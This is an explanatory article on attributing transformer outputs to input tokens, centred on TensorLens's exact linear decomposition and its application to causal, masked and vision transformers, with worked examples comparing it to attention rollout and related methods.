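# Attribution for causal, masked and vision transformers: does one linear decomposition serve all three?

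## Transformers, attribution and the three model families

A transformer is a neural network that turns its input into a sequence of vectors and updates them layer by layer. In each update, a vector takes in a weighted mixture of the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, which was designed for machine translation. Later transformers generate text, search and sort documents, and classify images.

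People who use such a model often want to know which parts of the input a given output came from. An attribution method gives each part a score. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) bases its scores on an exact identity. For any one input, the model's output equals a sum of linear contributions, one from each input token, plus a bias term. The paper applies this identity to models that generate text, models that fill in missing words and models that recognise images. Even if the identity holds for all three, the scores may not mean the same thing in each. The reason depends on what the three kinds of model have in common and how they differ.

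### One token through one block

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) uses the fragment "the key to the cabinets" because the verb that follows must agree with the singular "key", even though the plural "cabinets" is nearer. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word here is one token, the fragment has five. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector of D numbers, in a table. D was 512 in the original transformer. Attention by itself ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector to each embedding to encode the token's position.

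A transformer repeats a unit called a block, which begins with attention. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update the fifth token, "cabinets", the model takes the dot product of its query with each token's key and divides by the square root of the key's dimension, so that the scores do not grow with the dimension. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives attention weights that are never negative and add up to one. For example, scores of 0, 2, 0, 0 and 1 give weights of about 0.08, 0.56, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.21. The model then adds up the five value vectors in these proportions and multiplies the sum by an output matrix.

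A real layer does this several times in parallel, with separate matrices each time, and each such copy is a head. The original transformer had eight per layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rearranged the standard formula to make plain that the heads simply add their results. For the token at position i,

attention output at i = Σₕ Σⱼ aʰᵢⱼ · Wʰ_O Wʰ_V xⱼ

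where xⱼ is the vector of token j, aʰᵢⱼ is the weight that head h gives it, and Wʰ_V and Wʰ_O are that head's value and output matrices. The weights fix which tokens the head draws on. The product of the two matrices fixes what it takes from them. These are separate matters, and a good deal of trouble with attention as an explanation comes from looking only at the weights.

The model adds the attention output to the vector that "cabinets" already had. This is the residual connection, and thanks to it the original embedding has a direct route up through the network. Next comes normalisation: the model subtracts the mean of the vector's D entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. (Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each addition; many later designs normalise before each step instead.)

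The feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately. One matrix widens the vector, from 512 entries to 2,048 in the original transformer, a nonlinear activation function acts on each entry, and a second matrix restores the vector's original length. The original activation function was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Another residual addition and normalisation complete the block. The vector at "cabinets" now also contains some information from "key", and the next block mixes these already mixed vectors again. After the last block, an output layer multiplies the final vector at some position by a matrix with one set of weights for each possible answer. This produces the logits, one number per word or class, which a softmax turns into probabilities.

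### Three families

Causal models, masked models and vision transformers are all stacks of such blocks. They differ in four traits.

| | Causal model | Masked model | Vision transformer (ViT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a token can draw on | itself and earlier tokens | every token | normally every token |
| Usual training task | predict the next token | fill in hidden tokens | name the class of a labelled image |
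| Readout position | last token | a [MASK] token, or [CLS] for classification | usually [CLS] |
| Input token | word or word piece | word or word piece | image patch |
| Examples | GPT, Llama, Pythia | BERT, RoBERTa, ModernBERT | ViT-Base, ViT-Large |

The readout position is the token whose final vector the output layer uses. In a causal model this is the last token, because each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The model enforces this by setting the attention scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. In the example, "key" cannot draw on "cabinets", which comes later. The model predicts the verb from the final vector of "cabinets", which can draw on every earlier token. Engineers usually call causal models "decoder-only" and masked models "encoder-only".

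BERT, the best-known masked model, has no such restriction. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, wanted every word's vector to reflect the text on both sides of it. This rules out ordinary next-word training, because over several layers information about a word could reach the position that predicts it through neighbouring positions. Instead, they picked 15% of the word pieces at random and trained the model to recover them. They replaced 80% of the chosen pieces with a special [MASK] token and 10% with a random token, and left 10% unchanged, to reduce the mismatch with later use, where no [MASK] appears.

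Devlin and colleagues also put a [CLS] token, which corresponds to no word, at the front of every input and used [SEP] tokens to separate sentences. When somebody fine-tunes BERT (trains it further on labelled examples) to classify text, the classifier reads the final vector at [CLS]. They note that this vector is not a meaningful summary of the sentence before fine-tuning. For other tasks, the model predicts a missing word from the vector at [MASK] and labels each word in a sentence from that word's own vector. A masked model therefore has no single readout position, so anyone computing an attribution for it has to state which position the attribution explains.

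Masked models get less attention than chatbots but are heavily used. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports that BERT-Base had 90 million downloads in March 2025. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) reports that encoder-based retrieval models made up more than half of the 100 most downloaded models on the Hugging Face hub. It also mentions masked models that screen prompts for toxic content before a larger model answers. ModernBERT, which the paper introduces, hides 30% of tokens and keeps [CLS] and [SEP].

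For images, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, changed the transformer as little as they could. They cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and multiplied each patch's colour values by one learned matrix to get its embedding. At that size, a patch has 768 colour values and a 512 by 512 pixel image gives 1,024 patches. A patch's embedding is a linear function of its pixels, whereas a word's embedding is looked up in a vocabulary table. They took the [CLS] token from BERT, attached the classifier to it, and trained on up to 303 million labelled images. The learned position vectors start out with no information about where a patch lies in the two-dimensional image.

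Models from different families usually differ in more than one trait. BERT-Base and the first GPT have nearly the same architecture apart from the causal mask, as Devlin and colleagues point out, but they also differ in training task and readout. Some models combine traits from different families, such as the small model Abnar and Zuidema trained from GPT-2 blocks with the causal mask removed and a [CLS] token added. If attributions for Pythia differ from those for BERT, the cause could be the mask, the training task, the readout position, or the data.

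Weller and colleagues removed some of this confusion with Ettin, a suite of paired causal and masked models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same configuration and were trained on the same data, up to 2 trillion tokens, so they differ only in attention pattern and training objective. An attribution study on these pairs could rule out size and data as explanations, but it could not separate the effect of the attention pattern from that of the objective, because the two change together.

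### What an attribution is a score for

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes the problem as attributing a network's prediction to its input features. An attribution method is a function that takes a model and an input with d features and returns d scores. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives this definition formally and adds that the "importance" these scores should measure has no rigorous mathematical basis. At minimum, a feature should get a non-zero score if changing it changes the prediction, and a score of zero if the model does not depend on it, but very different sets of scores can meet both requirements. For transformers, the usual features are whole tokens or patches, so each score covers all D numbers of an embedding.

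It also matters which output the scores explain. Let y be the final vector at the readout position, and suppose that y is a sum of vectors cⱼ, one for each input token j, leaving bias terms aside. The vector cⱼ is the contribution of token j. (In TensorLens the contributions come from the linear map T, an input-specific matrix for the whole model.) If the output layer has weights w for some word or class, the logit of that class is

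w · y = Σⱼ w · cⱼ

so w · cⱼ is a natural score for token j. It is positive if the token raised the logit and negative if it lowered it. A score of this kind is class-specific. One can instead ask how much each token contributed to the whole output vector, whatever the class, and take y · cⱼ. These class-agnostic scores add up to the squared length of y. Atad and colleagues define scores of both kinds.

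Attributing a logit and attributing the whole output vector can rank the same tokens in opposite orders. Suppose "key" contributes (0, 2) and "cabinets" contributes (4, −1), so the output vector y is (4, 1), and the verb "is" has output weights (0, 1). For the logit of "is", "key" scores 2 and "cabinets" scores −1, which add up to the logit of 1. For the whole vector, where a token's score is the dot product of its contribution with y, "key" scores 2 and "cabinets" scores 15, out of 17. The ranking reverses because most of y is in its first entry, which comes entirely from "cabinets" and concerns something other than the number of the verb, perhaps the topic of the sentence.

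### Attention rollout

Attention weights are not reliable attributions to individual words, although they are readily available and look like percentages. Using them this way is at least coherent in the first layer. By the fifth layer, the vector at the position of "cabinets" blends several words, so a large weight on that position is no longer a weight on that word.

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. For each layer l they average the attention weights over all heads into one matrix A_l. They then mix it half and half with the identity matrix I, to stand for the residual connection, and multiply the layers together:

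R = Â_L · Â_(L−1) ⋯ Â_1, with Â_l = ½ (A_l + I)

To get the entry of R for output position i and input token j, multiply the weights along each path from j up to i, then add the products. The row of R for the readout position serves as the attribution.

To test it, they used their small unmasked model, which had six layers and predicted whether the missing verb was singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a placeholder for unknown words and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with these changes averaged 0.29 for the raw attention weights of [CLS] in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. That is a large gain, but it was measured on a toy model with one narrow task. They also compared both methods with input gradients on 100 examples, using DistilBERT, a pretrained masked model fine-tuned to detect sentiment.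 The correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout, so neither method agreed much with the gradients. They also warned that rollout is biased towards the earliest tokens in causal models.

Rollout solves the problem of depth but not the others. It omits the value and output matrices, normalisation and the feed-forward layers, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) uses it only as a diagnostic of how attention spreads, not as a faithful attribution of the full model. These omissions are substantial. For example, a head may give "key" a weight of 0.56, but if its value and output matrices map the vector of "key" to nearly zero, "key" adds nearly nothing. Rollout's factor of one half also assumes that the residual connection and the attention output have equal shares, regardless of the lengths of the two vectors.

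Rollout also cannot show that "cabinets" counted against "is", because every entry of R is zero or positive. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) criticize rollout for this in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, since scores accumulate across layers where positive and negative contributions should have cancelled. The formula also doesn't include output weights, so the scores are the same for "is" and "are".

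In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) accept that attention weights do not directly determine the output, but still find them useful as one part of explanations for both BERT and ViT. According to Atad and colleagues, Goro Kobayashi and co-workers added the components that attention weights leave out: the output matrix in 2020, the residual connection and normalisation in 2021, and the feed-forward layer in 2023. TensorLens combines all of these, across all layers, into a single linear map.

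### Three questions that come apart

The algebra may carry over, because the three families use the same kinds of operation. But their blocks arrange those operations differently, and the formula has to match the arrangement.

A contribution may not mean the same thing in each model family. A share of the output attributed to the word "key" is easy to interpret. It is much harder to interpret a share attributed to [CLS], which stands for no part of the text or image, or to [MASK], which marks the word the model has to guess.

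The attributions may not be equally faithful across the three families, where faithful means that removing the highest-scoring tokens changes the output most. Atad and colleagues report that their scores clearly beat older attention-based ones on BERT and on image classifiers, but that the results on causal language models were "less clear-cut".

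## How a whole transformer is written as one linear map

A transformer is not a linear function of its input, because the softmax, the normalisation and the activation function are nonlinear. Normalisation, for example, gives the same result for a vector and for its double. But each of them only supplies numbers that the model multiplies vectors by. The softmax supplies the attention weights, normalisation divides each token's vector by a standard deviation, and the activation function passes on some fraction of each entry. Otherwise, the model only adds vectors and multiplies them by fixed matrices.

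We can therefore record those numbers during one run, then run the model again with them in place of the nonlinear steps. On the same input, this frozen forward pass gives the same output as the original model. It is linear, or affine (linear plus a constant) if the model has biases, so its output splits into one contribution per input token.

Elhage and colleagues described this idea for attention. They imagined running a model twice, first to collect the attention weights and then with those weights fixed, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. They studied causal models with at most two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and they set aside biases and normalisation. Atad and colleagues extended the idea to every part of a standard transformer.

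### An example with one number per token

Suppose that each token's vector has a single entry, so D = 1, and that the model has one block with one head, no normalisation and no biases. The input has two tokens, with the values 1 and 2, and the readout position is the second token. Its attention weights are 0.25 on the first token and 0.75 on itself. The product of the head's value and output matrices is just a number here, and it is 2. The feed-forward layer computes 0.5 · ReLU, so it halves positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The model then computes:

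- attention: 2 × (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2) = 3.5
- residual connection: 3.5 + 2 = 5.5
- feed-forward layer: 0.5 × ReLU(5.5) = 2.75
- residual connection: 2.75 + 5.5 = 8.25

ReLU left 5.5 unchanged, so for this input the feed-forward layer and its residual connection together multiply by 1.5. We can therefore split the output of 8.25 between the tokens. The first token reaches the readout position only through attention, so it contributes 1.5 × 2 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. The second token gets there through both attention and the residual connection, so it contributes 1.5 × (2 × 0.75 + 1) × 2 = 7.5. The two contributions add up to 8.25.

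The first token thus supplies about 9% of the output. Its attention weight is 25%, and attention rollout gives it 12.5%. Rollout leaves out two things, which causes errors in opposite directions. One is the value-output weight of 2, which strengthens attention relative to the residual connection, and the other is that the second input is twice as large as the first.

In a causal model, the first token can draw only on itself, with an attention weight of 1. Its own output is 1.5 × (2 × 1 + 1) × 1 = 4.5. The linear map T for this input is therefore a table of four numbers:

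| | Input token 1 | Input token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at token 1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Output at token 2 | 0.75 | 3.75 |

Each number is the amount that one unit of an input token adds to an output. Multiplying the bottom row by the inputs 1 and 2 gives contributions of 0.75 and 7.5.

### Why one number per pair of tokens is not enough

In real models, token vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, also called channels. Attention mixes information between tokens, while a feed-forward layer mixes the channels of each token separately. A table with one number per pair of tokens cannot describe both, because it multiplies every channel of a token by the same number.

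In the earlier example, "the key to the cabinets", suppose that vectors have two channels, one for topic and one for grammatical number. One head copies the number channel from "key" to the position of "cabinets", and another copies the topic channel from "cabinets" to itself. The result combines the number of "key" with the topic of "cabinets". No single weight on "key" can produce this, because any weight that keeps its number also brings in its topic.

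What the description needs is a D-by-D matrix, or block, for each pair of tokens. The block Tᵢⱼ states how much each channel of input token j adds to each channel of output token i. For L tokens there are L² such blocks, and the output at token i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ

where xⱼ is the vector that enters the first block of the transformer at token j, and bᵢ is the part of the output that comes from the model's biases. The contribution of token j is Tᵢⱼ xⱼ. An entry of T has four indices: output token, output channel, input token and input channel. Mathematicians call such an array a fourth-order tensor, hence the name TensorLens.

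### Vectorisation and the Kronecker product

Vectorisation stacks all L token vectors into one column x with L·D entries. T then becomes an ordinary (L·D) × (L·D) matrix whose sub-matrices are the blocks Tᵢⱼ. A product of such matrices is easier to work with than a chain of four-index arrays.

The Kronecker product, written ⊗, builds a matrix of this size from two smaller ones. If A is an L-by-L matrix and M is a D-by-D matrix, then A ⊗ M replaces each entry aᵢⱼ of A with the block aᵢⱼ M. For example, if the second row of A is (0.25, 0.75), the second row of blocks in A ⊗ M is 0.25 M and 0.75 M.

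Multiplying the long column x by A ⊗ M gives, at token i, the vector Σⱼ aᵢⱼ M xⱼ. This is exactly what an attention head computes if A contains its attention weights and M is the product of its output and value matrices. Kronecker products also combine in a simple way:

(A₂ ⊗ M₂)(A₁ ⊗ M₁) = (A₂ A₁) ⊗ (M₂ M₁)

A head in one layer followed by a head in the next acts like a single head with attention weights A₂A₁ and value-output matrix M₂M₁. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head.

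(Atad and colleagues stack the entries channel by channel instead of token by token, and they write token vectors as rows. Their formulas therefore have the two factors of each Kronecker product in the opposite order, with the weight matrices transposed. The blocks describe the same map.)

### The operator for each part of a block

**Attention.** Let Aʰ be the matrix of attention weights of head h. The operator for the whole attention layer is the sum over its heads:

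T_att = Σₕ Aʰ ⊗ Wʰ_O Wʰ_V

The query and key matrices do not appear because they are used only to compute Aʰ, which is now a fixed matrix. In general, the sum does not reduce to a single Kronecker product, because heads differ in which tokens they attend to and in the information they extract from those tokens.

**Normalisation.** Only the standard deviation σ has to be frozen. Subtracting the mean is already linear, since it amounts to multiplying by the matrix C = I − J/D, where I is the identity matrix and J is a D-by-D matrix of ones. With γ for the learned scale, the block for token i is

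(T_norm)ᵢᵢ = (1/σᵢ) · diag(γ) · C

where diag(γ) is the matrix with the entries of γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All blocks between different tokens are zero. For example, the vector (5, 1) has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. C turns it into (2, −2), and dividing by 2 gives (1, −1). The learned shift β becomes part of the bias term.

**Feed-forward layer.** Let W₁ be the matrix that widens a token's vector, W₂ the matrix that restores its length, and z an entry of the widened vector, including its bias. The activation function φ acts on each such entry, and one can always write

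φ(z) = (φ(z)/z) · z

The ratio φ(z)/z is the number to freeze. For ReLU it is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. For GELU, the smoother activation function in BERT and ViT, an entry of 1 becomes about 0.84 and an entry of −1 becomes about −0.16, so the ratios are 0.84 and 0.16. At z = 0 the ratio is undefined, but any finite value will do, because both functions are zero there. If rᵢ is the list of ratios at token i, the block for that token is

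(T_ff)ᵢᵢ = W₂ · diag(rᵢ) · W₁

Again, all blocks between different tokens are zero.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that GELU prevents the same treatment of feed-forward layers. The ratio gets around this problem for one input at a time, but the result is less informative than it is for attention. A head's value-output matrix is the same for every input, so researchers can study it once and apply what they learn to other inputs. The frozen feed-forward matrix changes with each token and input, so it describes a single computation rather than a lasting mechanism.

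**Residual connection.** If a layer has the operator G, the layer and its residual connection together have the operator G + I.

### From one block to the whole model

In the original design, normalisation follows each residual addition. The operator for the nth block is then

Tₙ = T_norm2 · (T_ff + I) · T_norm1 · (T_att + I)

The factors act from right to left: attention and its residual connection, the block's first normalisation, the feed-forward layer and its residual connection, and the second normalisation. Blocks that normalise before each layer have the same kinds of factors in a different order. For a model with N blocks, the whole linear map is

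T = T_N · T_(N−1) ⋯ T_2 · T_1

Expanding such a product shows how many routes information can take. Two attention layers without normalisation or feed-forward layers give

(T_att2 + I)(T_att1 + I) = I + T_att1 + T_att2 + T_att2 · T_att1

The first term is the direct route along the residual connections. The others go through a head in one layer or in both. With 12 heads per layer, a typical number in the models of Elhage and colleagues, there are 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 routes. Twelve such layers have 13¹² routes, or about 23 trillion. Elhage and colleagues tried to understand individual routes, which is feasible only in very small models. TensorLens adds up all the routes, so T measures how much of an output came from a token but not by which routes. Multiplying only the operators of selected layers or heads recovers some of this information, and Atad and colleagues note that their method allows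 this.

The formula also shows what attention rollout leaves out. Suppose a model has H heads per layer and no normalisation, feed-forward layers or biases, and every head's value-output matrix is the identity divided by H. The operator for each attention layer plus its residual connection is (A_l + I) ⊗ I, where A_l is the average of the attention weights over the heads of layer l. Multiplying over N layers gives 2ᴺ · R ⊗ I, where R is the rollout matrix. So, up to a constant factor, rollout exactly describes a transformer that only copies whole vectors.

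### The bias term

Many models add learned constants, called biases, in their linear layers and in normalisation. Biases do not come from any input token, so the decomposition has to keep them separate from the tokens' contributions.

The query and key biases affect only the attention weights, so the frozen weights already include their effect. A value bias adds the same vector to the layer's output at every position, whatever the attention weights are, because each token's weights sum to one. In the feed-forward layer, the ratios scale the bias added before the activation function.

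Each later step then transforms the biases of the earlier ones, just as it transforms the token vectors. If b_att and b_ff are the biases of the attention and feed-forward layers, and β₁ and β₂ are the shifts of the two normalisations, the bias of one block is

b_block = β₂ + T_norm2 · (b_ff + (T_ff + I)(β₁ + T_norm1 · b_att))

Atad and colleagues omit the identity from the factor (T_ff + I) in their appendix. This must be a slip, since the earlier biases also pass through the residual connection. We get the whole model's bias by applying each block's operator to the bias accumulated so far and adding that block's own bias.

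In the width-1 example, suppose the feed-forward layer adds a bias of −1 before applying ReLU. It then computes 0.5 × ReLU(4.5) = 2.25, so the output is 7.75 instead of 8.25. The tokens still contribute 0.75 and 7.5, and the bias contributes the remaining −0.5.

Now suppose the bias is −6. The number that enters ReLU is −0.5, so the feed-forward layer outputs zero and its ratio is zero. The output is 5.5, to which the tokens contribute 0.5 and 5. The bias has changed both contributions, even though the bias term itself is zero. In general, the bias term depends on the input, because the frozen attention weights, normalisation factors and ratios of the later layers all act on the earlier biases.

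### Three ways to get one score per token

A block of T contains D² numbers, too many to show as a heat map over a sentence or an image. Atad and colleagues give three ways to reduce it to one score for each pair of an output token i and an input token j:

| Score | Formula | Can be negative? | Sum over all input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | ‖Tᵢⱼ‖ | no | no fixed meaning |
| Input-output projection | yᵢ · Tᵢⱼ xⱼ | yes | squared length of yᵢ, minus yᵢ · bᵢ |
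| Class projection | w · Tᵢⱼ xⱼ | yes | logit of the class, minus its bias terms |

The two projections of the contribution Tᵢⱼ xⱼ are its class-agnostic score, which uses yᵢ, and its class-specific score, which uses w, the output weights of one word or class. Taking the dot product of both sides of the equation for yᵢ with yᵢ or w gives the sum of the corresponding scores.

The norm measures the size of the block and doesn't depend on the token's vector. In the width-1 example, it gives scores of 0.75 and 3.75, a ratio of one to five. The actual contributions have a ratio of one to ten, because the second input is twice the first. With more dimensions, the discrepancy can be much greater. A block with a large norm may still map the token's vector to nearly zero, so the token gets a high score for a negligible contribution.

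For the same example, the input-output scores are 8.25 × 0.75 ≈ 6.19 and 8.25 × 7.5 ≈ 61.88. They add up to about 68.06, which is 8.25 squared. If a class has an output weight of −1, its class scores are −0.75 and −7.5, which add up to its logit of −8.25. Both tokens lower this class's logit, which cannot be seen from the norm.

So only the two projections divide up a definite quantity, which makes them easier to interpret as shares. They do not necessarily identify the tokens whose removal would change the output most.

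### Computing the map

T can be computed without building and multiplying all these large matrices. The Jacobian of a function is the table of its partial derivatives, which measure how fast each output entry changes with each input entry. For a linear function, this table is the function's matrix. Atad and colleagues therefore patch the model to use the stored attention weights, normalisation factors and activation ratios, then use standard automatic differentiation software to compute the patched model's Jacobian, which is T. Running the patched model on an input of zeros gives the bias term.

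The Jacobian of the original model can't be used as the linear map, because its derivatives also include how the attention weights, standard deviations and ratios change with the input. For example, normalisation turns both (5, 1) and (10, 2) into (1, −1), because doubling a vector also doubles its standard deviation. Scaling the vector up doesn't change the output, so the ordinary Jacobian multiplied by (5, 1) gives (0, 0). With the standard deviation frozen at 2, the Jacobian multiplied by (5, 1) gives the correct output, (1, −1).

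GELU gives a less extreme mismatch, with an output of 0.84 and a slope of 1.08 at z = 1. Using the slope and adding a constant of −0.24 to the bias term would also give an exact formula, but the tokens would then share 1.08 instead of 0.84. Exactness at one input therefore doesn't determine how much belongs to the tokens and how much to the bias. Atad and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the ratio for its simplicity, not because it gives the best linear approximation.

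The full map has L²D² entries. BERT-Base has vectors of 768 entries, so a text of 128 tokens needs about 9.7 billion numbers, or 39 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. But an attribution usually concerns only one readout position, so it needs only the blocks for that output token, a slice with L·D² entries. For the same text, that is about 75 million numbers, or 0.3 gigabytes. In their experiments, Atad and colleagues compute only this slice, for either the last token or [CLS].

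Someone who needs the full map can set one input entry to one and the rest to zero, then run the frozen model without its biases. The output is one column of T. Repeating this for every entry takes L·D runs, or 98,304 for the BERT example, but the GPU never has to hold the whole map at once.

Even with the slice, memory limited Atad and colleagues to models of about 1 billion parameters and inputs of moderate length. The two projection scores can be computed much more efficiently. The class score of token j is the dot product of xⱼ with the gradient of the frozen logit with respect to xⱼ. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives this gradient for all tokens. The same method works for the input-output projection if yᵢ is held fixed as the weights on the output's entries. Only the norm score requires the blocks themselves.

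### The same construction in large causal models

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, had already applied this construction to complete causal models. The work grew out of research on image-denoising networks with ReLU and no biases, for which the ordinary Jacobian multiplied by the input reproduces the output exactly. Transformers lack this property, so Golden treated the attention weights, normalisation factors and nonlinear parts of the activation functions as constants when computing derivatives. The result, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian, has one matrix per input token, and these matrices correspond to the blocks Tᵢⱼ for the last token. The gated feed-forward layers of recent models need a slightly different split.

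Golden tested models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 families. The largest was Llama 3.3 70B, with its weights compressed to 4 bits. To check the construction, Golden multiplied each token's vector by its matrix, added the results and compared the sum with the model's output vector. The relative error, meaning the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the output, was around 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit precision and around 10⁻³ in 16-bit.

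Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a revised version of the paper, repeated the check in 64-bit precision on models up to Qwen 3 14B. The relative error fell below 10⁻¹³, while the ordinary Jacobian did not come close to reproducing the model's output. The error shrank in step with the precision of the arithmetic, as one would expect from rounding. These results confirm that the construction works in practice on large causal models. They don't test the attributions, since any exact way of dividing up the output would pass the same check.

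Many of the models Golden studied have no biases in their linear layers or normalisation, so the token contributions alone add up to the output. BERT and the original ViT have biases, so their decompositions need the additional term.

Computing the full set of matrices is feasible for short inputs. For an 8-token prompt, it took about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. For longer inputs, Golden used an approximate method that finds only the strongest components of each matrix. It found the top 16 components for prompts of up to 100 tokens with Gemma 3 4B, and the single strongest one for prompts of over 400 tokens.

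Those components come from a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of an input direction and an output direction, each with a strength. Golden found that a few pairs account for most of each matrix. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The words nearest to the strong output directions include "most" and "first", both plausible continuations. Those nearest to the strong input directions include "bridge" and "Marin", along with words that have no clear connection to the prompt. This suggests that the blocks contain information about what a token contributes, and that collapsing each block to one score loses it. But the evidence consists of readings from a few prompts.

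Golden also tried using the matrices to steer models. In one trial, Golden applied an intermediate layer's matrices for the phrase "The Golden Gate" to the prompt "Here is a painting of the", and Qwen 3 8B then described the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden presents this as a pilot result, with one example from each of three models.

### No step depends on the model family

Golden worked only with causal models, but the derivation doesn't use the causal mask. Attention enters the formula as a table of weights, and a causal mask sets some of them to zero. In the width-1 example, suppose we remove the mask and the first token has an attention weight of 0.5 on each token. Its output becomes 1.5 × (2 × 1.5 + 1) = 6, and each token contributes 3. The formula stays the same, but the zero in the top right corner of T becomes 1.5.

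The derivation also does not depend on what the tokens represent. The vector xⱼ can come from a vocabulary table or from the pixels of an image patch, because the blocks of T act on its D entries in the same way. The readout position affects only the choice of i.

The derivation requires that attention adds up token vectors in fixed proportions once the attention weights are known, that normalisation rescales each vector, and that the activation function is zero at zero. Standard models of all three families meet these conditions. Atad and colleagues released code that supports the causal models OPT, Pythia, Phi-1.5 and Llama, the masked models BERT and RoBERTa, and ViT for images. It includes a demonstration for both text and images, and instructions for adding other models.

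## What the linear map leaves out

The linear map T reproduces a model's output exactly, but so do countless other maps. Stack the token vectors of any input into one column x, and let y be the output at the readout position. The matrix

M = y xᵀ / ‖x‖²

turns x into y, because xᵀx equals the squared length ‖x‖² and cancels. Building M takes no knowledge of the model beyond its output.

In the example with one number per token, the inputs were 1 and 2 and the output was 8.25. M splits the output in proportion to the squares of the inputs, 1 to 4, so the tokens get 1.65 and 6.6. T gives them 0.75 and 7.5, which also add up to 8.25. Real models leave far more freedom in choosing the map. For BERT-Base and a text of 128 tokens, an exact map has about 75 million entries and has to satisfy only 768 equations, one for each entry of the output.

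The case for T must therefore rest on its construction. Each factor of T is a step the model carried out on this input, with the weights it used. One can check the consequences in the causal version of the example, where the first token had an output of 4.5 and the second token could not affect it. T attributes none of that output to the second token, whereas M attributes 3.6 of it.

### Ratio or tangent

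Following the model's own steps narrows the choice of linear map but still leaves more than one. At an activation function, as with GELU, one can use the slope of the tangent instead of the ratio of output to input and add the remaining constant to the bias term. Llama models use Swish, which multiplies a number z by a fraction between 0 and 1 that grows with z. At z = 2 the ratio is 0.881 and the derivative is 1.091, so the tangent line is 1.091 · z − 0.420.

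The two rules can distribute credit differently. Suppose one token contributes 3 to z and another contributes −1. The ratio rule assigns them 2.64 and −0.88 of the output. The tangent rule assigns them 3.27 and −1.09, and assigns −0.42 to the bias. At z ≈ −1.28, where Swish reaches its minimum, the tangent is flat, so the tangent rule credits the whole output of −0.28 to the bias, whereas the ratio rule credits all of it to the tokens.

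Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, use the tangent to linearize the activation function. They freeze attention weights and standard deviations, as TensorLens does. They tested their method on OPT-125M, a small causal model that uses ReLU. The ratio and the derivative are the same for ReLU, so their measurements also apply to T. They subtracted each token's contribution from the logits and recorded how much the log probability of the next word fell. Over about 189 million pairs of a context token and a predicted token, this measure correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient size. The largest contributions came mainly from words that often occur together with the next word, while grammatical links and references to the same entity mattered less.

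An exact decomposition could still reflect accidents of training more than the sentence being analysed. Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, examined this in translation models, whose decoders use both the source sentence and the words already produced. One of their two methods used Oh and Schuler's tangents to split each output vector into parts from the source, the target and the biases. The sizes and directions of these parts tracked translation quality over a whole corpus, but less well for individual sentences. Models trained on the same Russian–English data from different random starting points sometimes differed more than models trained for different translation tasks. This is a reason not to generalise from one BERT or one GPT to its whole family, though it doesn't undermine using T to explain one output of one model.

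### What a change in the input does

Even with tangents in place of the ratios, T still differs from the ordinary Jacobian. Both the map and the bias term in f(x) = T(x) x + b(x) depend on the input, so by the product rule a small change dx changes the output by

df = T dx + (dT) x + db

The frozen forward pass predicts only the first term. Tangents make up for what it misses at the activation functions, but not in attention or normalisation.

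Normalisation alone can make a token's contribution differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose two tokens supply the vectors (1, −1) and (9, −9) just before a normalisation. Their sum is (10, −10), with a standard deviation of 10, so the normalised vector is (1, −1). T attributes 90% of it to the second token. Without that token, the sum would be (1, −1), with a standard deviation of 1, and the normalised vector would still be (1, −1).

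Frozen attention causes the opposite error, giving no credit to a token that only determined which other token the model copied. For example, a model that can look things up in a list should answer "8" to the input "red 3 blue 8 blue". Suppose an early layer has written each colour into the vector of the number that follows it. At the last token, a later head forms its query from the final "blue" and compares it with the keys of the two numbers. The key at "8" contains "blue" and scores 4, and the key at "3" contains "red" and scores 0. Leaving the other tokens aside, the softmax gives attention weights of 0.982 and 0.018. The head's value-output matrix copies only the number. A weight of 1 on "8" would add 10 to its logit, and the value of "3" adds nothing to that logit, so the logit is 9.82.

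T attributes the whole logit, 9.82, to the token "8" and nothing to either "blue". But changing the first "blue" to "green" makes both scores 0 and both weights 0.5, and the logit drops to 5. Changing the last "blue" to "red" swaps the weights, and the logit drops to 0.18. So T identifies the token that supplied the answer but leaves out the tokens that selected it, which are the ones most needed to explain why the model answered "8" and not "3".

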